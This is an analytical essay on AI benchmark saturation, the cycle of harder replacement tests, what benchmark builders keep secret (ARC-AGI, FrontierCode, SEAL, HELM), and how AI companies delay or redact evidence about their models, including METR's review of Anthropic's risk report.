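| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 88.3% | 21.5% |

On the older version, the five models score within five points of one another and SWE-2 comes first. On the newer version, GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high as SWE-2. The older version was saturated, meaning the best models scored so near its ceiling that it no longer reliably separated them.

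The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% because benchmarks contain mistakes. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors, so Lee (2026) argues in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model can't honestly score much above 93%. The best model scored 43.9% when MMLU came out in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

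Models can saturate a test without mastering the skill it measures. Terminal-Bench 4 shows that plenty of command-line work was still too hard for models that scored about 90% on the older version. Saturation also differs from a stall, in which the best models bunch together well below the ceiling because no developer knows how to do better. A new method can separate those scores again, but a saturated test leaves no room for an advance to show. A test with very few items may fail to separate models at any level because luck hides the differences. Adding similar items would fix that, whereas a saturated test needs harder ones.

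### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure saturation. They take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, and compare the gap between them with the noise in the test:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items, and SE is the standard error of the gap, or roughly how much the gap typically varies by chance. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7.

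Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on a test with 400 items. The two terms under the root, 0.92 × 0.08 and 0.89 × 0.11, add up to 0.1715. Dividing that sum by 20, the square root of 400, and then taking the square root gives a standard error of 9.3 percentage points. The gap between the models is three points, so R is 0.32 and S is about 0.90. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and S to about 0.59.

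Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and they didn't want the size of a test to dominate the index. The drawback is that a test with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. By the usual formula, a three-point gap on 10,000 items is more than seven standard errors, so the test clearly separates the two models and S is practically zero. On 400 items, the usual formula gives an S of 0.12 instead of 0.90.

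Akhtar and colleagues found that using n instead of √n hardly changed the order of their benchmarks from most to least saturated (the rank correlation was 0.92). But only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The formula for S also leaves out the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top scores are indistinguishable and near the ceiling, and "stagnated" if they are indistinguishable but not near it. But the formula uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so S doesn't distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an S of 0.99 although the best models score only about 79% on it.

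### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which AI companies had used in their reports between 2022 and 2025. They found that 29 were highly saturated, with an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of these had an S of at least 0.9.

A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the strongest factors in a regression that included the others. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because having more items lowers both the standard error and S. Using more items is still good advice, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

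Several other features mattered less than benchmark builders might expect. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but mostly because they were newer. Expert-written benchmarks, however, seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of a similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to developers repeatedly optimising for the same target. That is plausible, but any fixed test gets easier as models improve, even if nobody optimises for it. Their data are a single snapshot of leaderboards, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

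They also found no measurable difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large benefit and is weak evidence against secrecy. Suppose secrecy cuts the saturation rate from 50% to 25%. The expected number of saturated private benchmarks would fall from two to one, but chance alone would produce one or none 31% of the time even if secrecy had no effect.

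Benchmark builders hide questions mainly to keep scores accurate, not to delay saturation, and accurate scores will still reach the ceiling if models really improve. A more useful test of secrecy would compare how well gains on public and private benchmarks carry over to fresh tasks.

### The replacement cycle

When leading models bunch together at the top of a benchmark, developers can't use it to tell whether a change has helped, and buyers can't use it to compare them. Someone then funds a harder test. If it separates the models well, companies begin to report their scores on it, and it becomes the next target.

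GLUE went through this cycle almost immediately. Its builders released it in 2018 and had published a harder successor, SuperGLUE, by 2019. MMLU lasted longer. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create a replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4% on the new test, and by April 2026 the top score had reached 44.7%, according to Lee.

The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to compare benchmarks shows how much feedback a developer loses as its model approaches the top. If a model scores p on n equally hard items, the standard error of its estimated capability is

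1 / (a√(n·p(1 − p))),

where a is the slope of the curve. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, so a developer needs about five times as many items to measure its model's capability equally well. A test can also be too hard. At a score of 2%, the developer needs almost 13 times as many items as at 50%. A new benchmark that nearly defeats every model therefore gives developers little help at first, however much attention it gets, and becomes most useful for hill-climbing when models can solve about half of it.

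### METR's tasks run out

METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem by including tasks that take humans anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. But the method needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks.

A model as strong as Opus 4.6 would score close to the ceiling on an ordinary benchmark. On METR's measure, its estimate was instead very uncertain, at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to about 8 or 20 hours. An apparent jump in the trend at that point could therefore have been due to which tasks METR happened to have.

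Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Having two people attempt each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000. Few experienced programmers could take part without leaving their jobs for a month.

Using longer tasks also delays saturation only briefly. With the time horizon doubling about every four months, extending the longest tasks from 30 hours to 160 would add only about ten months. Building and timing the tasks could take much of that time.

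For the longer tasks in METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues used estimates of how long people would take. Estimating is much cheaper than timing people, but an error in the estimates directly affects the time horizon.

### FrontierCode

Cognition replaced its own benchmark, FrontierCode, even faster. It released the first version, with 150 programming tasks, in June 2026 (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Most coding benchmarks test only whether a program works, but FrontierCode also grades whether the project's maintainers would accept the change, which depends on things such as its style, its tests and whether it alters code it shouldn't. More than 20 leading open-source developers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

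Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, less than five months later. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more "blocking criteria", conditions that a solution must meet to score anything. Many of these concern thoroughness. For example, the instructions may mention a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, and a thorough programmer would fix both.

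The best model on version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 54.6%, so that version was not saturated in the strict sense. But the scores of eight leading models spanned only 10.7 points. On version 2.0, the same models ranged from 17.7% to 45.5%, a spread of 27.8 points. Cognition seems to have made its benchmark harder before scores reached a ceiling, because a harder test separated the models better.

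Cognition also competes on this benchmark. In September it advertised that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. When Cognition moved to version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth among the eight models. One explanation is that SWE-2 was better adapted to the older kind of task than to programming in general.

A comparison with Kimi K3 makes this less clear. Cognition built SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning, and SWE-2 led it by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. The improvement from Cognition's own training therefore carried over in full to harder tasks. SWE-2 may have lost ground to its rivals mainly because it started from a weaker model, whose weaknesses the older test didn't reveal.

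### Who makes the harder tests

University researchers built GLUE and MMLU. Harder tests now require scarce specialists, and organisations with an interest in the results often fund the work. OpenAI paid the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified. Cognition pays for FrontierCode, which helps it improve a product it sells. Nonprofits such as METR have less to gain from a particular score, but they have smaller budgets than the companies they evaluate.

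A company that sells training tasks can also profit from publishing a benchmark. If the benchmark exposes a weakness in every leading model, the company can sell developers the tasks to correct it. This gives suppliers a reason to find real weaknesses quickly, which might speed up development, but also a reason to choose weaknesses that their products can fix.

AI can't yet take over test design, as METR found when it asked models to try. If that changed, the cycle could become much faster because the supply of experts would no longer limit it, though measuring how long people take to complete the tasks would still be slow.

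Specialists also find some skills much easier to test than others. Lee points out that real work often depends on other people, its goals can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. He expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones people care about. If developers concentrate on what they can measure, harder tests may have more effect on which skills improve than on how fast AI improves overall.

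### Does the cycle speed up development?

The timing suggests that harder tests mostly follow progress. Builders usually start on a new test when models are close to passing the old one, and need months to finish it. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU by 2023, and models kept improving during the two years before Humanity's Last Exam appeared. By February 2026, METR's tasks could no longer put a useful upper limit on the best model's ability, and programming ability continued to rise before the longer tasks arrived in November.

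These cases show that progress can continue without one test, but not that it would continue as fast without any tests. During those months, developers still had other public benchmarks, private tests, and pretraining loss. A company can also write its own harder questions as soon as the public ones become too easy.

A new test could still lead to some gains sooner by revealing a problem that developers had overlooked. FrontierCode 2.0 describes what its builders mean by thoroughness and gives examples, so a developer could train a model to be thorough without seeing the test's tasks. This description might be more valuable than the scores, particularly to a company whose own tests check only whether code runs.

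Researchers could compare progress on many skills over time to check whether harder tests speed up development. If they do, progress on a skill should slow after its main test saturates and pick up again when a harder one appears. Skills that already have a good test should show no such pattern. The saturated test can't measure the slowdown, so researchers would have to run older models on the newer test. They would also need to account for test builders' preference for skills they expect to improve soon, since a test that every model fails for years attracts little interest.

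Until someone does this, the best guess is that the cycle has a small effect on general ability and a larger one on specific skills that companies had not been measuring. The rapid rise in scores after a new benchmark appears is poor evidence either way, because models would have improved on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, after early 2025 even if nobody had published it.

### Unsolved problems as tests

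In mathematics, some developers have moved from exam questions to problems that nobody has solved. These problems have no answer key to leak, and a correct proof is convincing however the model was trained. The hardest ones are also well beyond the best models, which leaves room to measure improvement.

But unsolved problems are a poor way to measure models. Once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so each problem works as a test only once. Nobody knows beforehand how hard a problem is, and some turn out to have easy solutions that people had missed. Companies also choose which results to announce. Suppose one model solves 5% of the 100 problems it tries, and another solves 1% of 500. Each company can announce five solutions, and the models will look equally good unless the companies also report their failures.

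For the same reason, famous problems are of little use for hill-climbing. A developer comparing two training methods needs frequent results, and it learns very little from a success that comes once in a hundred attempts. Any effect these problems have on the pace of development is more likely to come from prestige and investment. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett describes AI companies racing to solve the best-known problems to demonstrate what their models can do. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

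Companies may also expect work on mathematics to make their models better at other things. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that automating proofs is key to more general reasoning. This spending shows that companies believe the idea, but doesn't establish that it is correct. If it is, the race could speed up progress well beyond mathematics.

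Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, objected to the race. Tao (2026) published their joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that using these problems "as a benchmark is detrimental to the science of mathematics".

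Tao and the other signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. A solution is therefore only a proxy for understanding. If companies produce solutions quickly and announce them before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work, the number of solved problems can rise without the understanding that used to come with it. The signatories also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems that AI may now solve first.

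This resembles the distinction between score gains and capability gains, except that mathematicians bear the loss. The AI really has become better at proving theorems, but people's understanding of mathematics, which was the reason for valuing the proofs, may not improve.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that having to interpret machine proofs may help them decide what is worth understanding. He adds that if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine, that is itself a discovery. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, though his argument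 doesn't depend on that.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but thinks the medallists should have examined their own institutions. Universities hire mathematicians largely on their publication lists, so the profession rewarded output before AI companies began to compete on it.

Neither reply resolves the medallists' main difficulty, which is that a proof checker can confirm a result but can't show whether anyone has learned from it. A benchmark for understanding would probably need mathematicians to read the proofs and judge how well they explain the new ideas. That would be slow and expensive, and the judges would often disagree, so companies have good reason to keep counting solved problems.

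## Which parts of a benchmark to keep secret

Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content secret and publish its design. For a test of medical reasoning, the builder would keep the questions, answers and scoring rules secret. It would publish its definition of medical reasoning, how it wrote the questions, and any evidence that models with high scores are also better at medical work. Outsiders could then judge whether the test measures something useful, and developers couldn't train on its questions.

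### Four tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare several existing tests with this ideal.

| Test | What the organiser hides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Questions in current use | Test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades |
| NIST's face recognition test | Images | Testing protocols, error rates and differences between demographic groups |
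| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad task categories and a general account of the method |
| HELM | Almost nothing | Questions, models' answers and scoring scripts |

The SAT comes closest. The College Board, which runs the test, publishes enough information for a university to decide whether the scores are worth using, and outside specialists review the test for fairness.

NIST publishes less about its exact tasks, but vendors have little reason to suspect it of favouritism because it is a government institute with no product to sell. Its reports also analyse errors, so a vendor can learn that its algorithm does badly on one group of people without receiving the images.

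Scale AI, which runs SEAL, hides about as much as NIST does, but it also sells training data to AI developers. A client could benefit even if no question leaked, because Scale AI might write similar tasks for its tests and its training data. Truong and colleagues raise this risk but don't document a case of it.

HELM covers 42 kinds of task with seven measures, and anyone can rerun it. Only a few items are secret, such as medical records that would expose patients. The drawback is that developers can train on nearly all of it.

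These cases suggest that people will trust a test without seeing its questions if they can examine its design and the organiser has no stake in the result. They provide little evidence about how secrecy affects the pace of AI development, because none includes a comparison of progress under hidden and public tests.

### ARC-AGI and the limits of hiding questions

Developers may be able to train for a test without its questions if its design is published. The best example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Official scores came from hidden puzzles, but the public puzzles were very similar.

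The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit this by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically, and training the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few hidden puzzles would be truly new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with both versions, perhaps unintentionally. As evidence, it notes that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC-AGI's usual number codes for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. This shows the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but not how much this raised its score.

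The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

ARC Prize's current rules also require companies to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private test, and forbid them from using it as a development tool. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already out. It plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year because it expects some questions to leak.

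At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. About six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% when it could also use OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning between turns. Hiding the questions, and making them unlike the public ones, did not keep the benchmark from saturating. (The study of 60 benchmarks also found no clear benefit from secrecy, though only four of its benchmarks were private.)

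The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can master new games of this type. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar tasks in general, because OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of similar games. The foundation counts such training as overfitting, but a hidden test can't detect it if the practice games are similar enough to the hidden ones.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the semi-private scores rise toward the public scores, the hidden questions may have leaked. This works only if ARC Prize knows which set is harder, and its documents are inconsistent about this. The April report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, whereas the current rules describe the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

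### Hiding how much each skill counts

A builder can also hide how it combines the results into one score. Suppose a benchmark covers programming and writing. If developers know that each counts for half, they may work only on the one they find easier to improve. Hiding the weights may lead them to work on both to be safe.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service exams in 1830. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when it holds. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and an employer pays for measured results on each. One task takes more effort than the other, but only the worker knows which.

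For a benchmark that tests two skills, let e₁ be a developer's effort on the easier skill and e₂ its effort on the harder one. The total cost is ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where λ is the cost of effort on the harder skill relative to the easier one. If λ is 1.2 and the developer knows that each skill has a weight of one half, effort on either skill earns the same reward, but effort on the harder skill costs 20% more. The developer therefore puts 0.50 units of effort into the easier skill and none into the harder one.

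Now suppose the builder will count only one skill, chosen by a secret coin toss. Each skill still counts for half on average, but a developer that neglects one may end up with nothing. If it dislikes risk, its best choice satisfies

e₁ + λe₂ = 1/(λ + 1) and exp(r(e₁ − e₂)) = λ,

where r measures how strongly it dislikes risk. With r = 4, the second equation puts the gap between the two efforts at about 0.05, and the first then gives efforts of 0.23 and 0.19. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

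| Situation | Effort on easier skill | Effort on harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| Known equal weights | 0.50 | 0 |
| Secret coin toss | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Secret coin toss, harder skill twice as costly | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Secret coin toss, developer indifferent to risk | 0.50 | 0 |

Secrecy spreads effort across the skills but reduces the total, from 0.50 units to 0.42 in the main example. It is therefore worthwhile only if the builder cares enough about balance. If a point on one skill is as good as a point on the other, known weights produce more total improvement.

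Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can be the best choice when the worker dislikes risk, only slightly prefers one task to the other, and knows something the employer doesn't. Hidden weights also work better when the measurements contain little noise, or when the same noise affects both tasks. If the employer knows which task is harder, it can instead announce a higher reward for that task.

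AI companies probably do not meet these conditions. A company that gets most of its publicity from coming first may prefer one outstanding result to two good ones, and would then have no reason to hedge. Companies can also choose which benchmarks to advertise.

Weights are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a developer knows from its own tests that its model gets 80% on programming and 60% on writing, and the benchmark returns a total of 75%. If the weights add up to one, programming must count for three quarters. To prevent this, the builder would have to draw new weights for each round, which would make scores from different rounds hard to compare.

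### When secrecy discourages useful work

Whether a benchmark builder should hide something depends on what developers would do if they knew it. Developers who knew the exact questions could memorise the answers, which helps nobody. But if they knew that a programming test rewards thoroughness, as FrontierCode 2.0 does, they could train their models to be thorough, which users want. Hiding what the test rewards would slow that improvement.

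Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can backfire. They describe a model by Ghalme and others (2021) in which people try to satisfy a hidden decision rule, and the rule can become less accurate when its designer doesn't know what those people believe about it. Similarly, developers who guess wrongly what a benchmark measures may change their models in ways its builder didn't anticipate.

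Secrecy can also favour some developers over others. In another model that Truong and colleagues cite, by Bechavod and others (2022), people work out a hidden rule by sharing their results, and those with better-informed contacts learn more. Similarly, a large company that has tested dozens of AI models can infer more about a hidden benchmark than a university group with one, so it has a better idea of what to work on.

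This is the strongest argument for publishing a benchmark's design. Every developer can then see what to improve, and the largest ones have less to discover on their own. But publishing the design also helps developers produce practice tasks, as happened with ARC-AGI. This is most harmful when a test uses an artificial puzzle to measure something broader, since practice on the puzzle may improve nothing else. If a benchmark's tasks closely resemble real work, practising similar tasks is useful in itself.

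### A simulation of public and private tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI industry, since no one has observed the same real industry with and without private benchmarks. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the proposal to hide a benchmark's content and publish its design.

The simulation has six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of users, as well as investors, a regulator and news media. Each developer has a level of ability in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. Every benchmark and every group of users gives each area a weight. Over 40 simulated months, developers decide what to improve, partly by guessing from their scores what the benchmarks reward. In some runs a language model makes the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator, and in others they follow fixed rules.

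Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best match that benchmark. In the runs with a language model, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three when they replaced public tests with private ones. In the rule-based runs, it narrowed on nine.

The gap changed because Dave and colleagues assumed that a private test weights the six areas somewhat differently from its public version. For example, the public version of a medical benchmark might give knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.35. A model with a knowledge level of 0.5 and a reasoning level of 0.8 would score about 0.61. If the private version's weights were 0.37 and 0.63, the same model would score about 0.69. The model would be no better at medicine and its users no happier, so the higher score would overstate its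 value by more. This example is simplified to two areas, but the weights differ by about as much as in the simulation.

The simulated clinical benchmark went wrong in this way because developers had become stronger in reasoning than in knowledge. On most of the other benchmarks, changing the weights brought scores closer to satisfaction. When private tests kept the public weights, no benchmark's scores moved consistently toward or away from satisfaction.

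Dave and colleagues scored the developers' final abilities with both sets of weights to separate changes in scoring from changes in the models. In the rule-based runs, scoring alone accounted for 93 to 96% of the change in the gap. The effect on capability was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. In those runs, private tests changed how well the scores matched users' experience but hardly changed what the developers built.

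This doesn't show that private benchmarks leave real progress unaffected. The 93 to 96% figure covers only the rule-based runs, and developers run by a language model may respond more to what they infer about a hidden test. The simulation also leaves out companies' internal tests, which guide much of their research. Some results depend on the chosen benchmark weights and estimates of what users need. For example, the gap on the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in rule-based runs that included a test of specialist knowledge from the start.

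Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Researchers could check, for example, whether the private version of a real benchmark rewards the same mix of skills as the public version. If models that are strong in reasoning rank higher on the private version of a knowledge test than on the public one, the two versions probably reward different mixes of skills.

### Other ways to protect a test

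Benchmark builders can also protect a test by limiting how often developers take it, how much they learn from each attempt, or how long the questions stay in use. The choice affects what feedback developers get and what outsiders have to trust the organiser about.

| Choice | What developers learn | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Submission limits | Full scores, but only a few | That the limits are the same for everyone |
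| Coarse scores | One total, or only whether a model improved | That the individual questions are sound |
| Refreshed questions | Scores on new questions each round | That the rounds are equally difficult |
| Delayed publication | Every question, once the round is over | The results, until the questions appear |
| Secure third-party testing | Whatever scores the tester releases | The tester and the security of its computers |

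Submission limits make it harder for developers to tune a system using repeated test scores, but they can exclude small developers. ARC Prize chooses which models to test in order to limit its costs and the exposure of its test questions. A commercial service normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify for the main ranking. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers needs a model that is good at more than ARC-AGI. Smaller teams can submit open-source systems, but ARC Prize verifies only a few.

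Coarse scores, as in the Ladder, let a developer see whether it is improving without revealing much about particular questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes only total scores for its hidden games, but game-by-game results for its public set. This protects the hidden games, though outsiders can't see which ones a model failed or whether a fault in the game caused the failure.

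Publishing a benchmark's old questions works well when new ones regularly replace them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that creates a new private test for each evaluation period and releases it afterwards. Outsiders can then check the results, and developers can study their models' mistakes. Developers may also train on the released questions, but by then those questions are no longer used for scoring.

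This combination probably balances feedback and trust best, but it suits only tests that are cheap to write. The first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, which few organisations could afford to repeat every few months.

Secure testing is designed for questions that are expensive to produce. Evaluators now usually rely on the developer's promise not to log the questions it receives. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) argues that contracts may not be enough, because questions can end up in later training data by accident. It proposes running the test in an environment where encryption and special hardware hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. The evaluator first prepares its questions and code on a mock interface.

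MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, already uses a related method, sending models to hospitals so that patients' data never leave the building. If a similar system worked for the largest language models, semi-private tests could become fully private. Developers could still practise on similar tasks and learn from the scores they receive.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and outsiders could not have found most of the errors because they had never seen the problems. Benchmark builders can reduce this risk by publishing evidence that their hidden questions are sound. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation used only games that at least two had completed on first sight. A low score is therefore unlikely to mean that a game is impossible.

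Conflicts of interest are also harder to detect. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that the owner of a private benchmark alone decides who takes it, when the questions change and how to score the answers. Even an honest choice of questions can favour some models. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, for example, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models each solve a random half of a large set of problems. If the builder keeps only the problems that the first model failed, that model scores zero and the other still scores about 50%. Readers can allow for this only if they know how the builder selected the questions.

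Public rules help outsiders notice such problems. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but states that donors get no access to hidden questions and that staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, though not every result. Its rules cap the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but all 12 of the GPT-6 Astra runs it reported cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. The extra spending may have been reasonable, but outsiders can see that it broke the rule because ARC Prize published the cap.

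Finally, secrecy excludes researchers who could learn from the questions. A student can examine every wrong answer on HELM and look for a pattern, but only Scale AI can do so on SEAL. This restriction may slow research into why models fail.

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) includes two options between these extremes in its classification of benchmarks. One is to publish the questions without the answers, which lets anyone look for errors but also lets a developer solve the questions and train on them. The other is to give academic researchers access to the whole test. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, but for a benchmark that influences investment or regulation, a few independent reviewers are probably worth that risk.

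## Restricted models, withheld results and the timing of release

AI companies can keep a model secret, just as benchmark builders can keep questions secret. A company usually knows how good its new model is weeks or months before anyone else does. It also decides when outsiders may test the model, what they may publish and who can use it. This affects how soon other people can respond to the model, but not what the model can do.

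### Three delays

The table separates three delays that a company can introduce between training a model and selling it to everyone.

| Delay | Who knows what the model can do | What everyone else has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Between training and outside testing | The developer | Older models |
| Between testing and publication | The developer and the testers, sometimes including a government | At most, the news that a test took place |
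| Between limited and general release | The developer, the testers and a few chosen customers | The company's announcement and whatever those customers report |

The developer's staff can still use the model for research, so keeping it from the public doesn't necessarily slow the developer down. But it may slow rivals, who can't study the model's answers or see which of their own ideas it confirms.

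The delays can add up to months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July but came out on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. The time horizon METR measures for AI models now doubles in roughly that time.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR wrote the review as part of its larger assessment of Anthropic, from which the company redacted most of the key evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent just over eleven weeks inside the company, until 29 October, and did the work of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

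The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so from these figures alone a reader could conclude that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had almost tripled its pace. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

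METR's staff also had internal data. According to their description, which Mowshowitz quotes, it included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power spent on each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. He argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that this claim doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models are included.

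Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration.

METR had negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether a finding depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let other people try to work out how fast Anthropic is progressing, though it might not settle the question.

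### Public and private versions

Anthropic's risk reports show that the public version can leave readers with a different impression from the full one. The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

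The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of pace. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

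METR had found more serious faults in an earlier report, from February, which relied heavily on unpublished tests and a staff survey. In its May review, METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that someone who saw only the published summary could hardly have noticed. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because better evidence had appeared since.

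### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI was more open with its pretraining loss record, which it published on 22 November. Pachocki acknowledges that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

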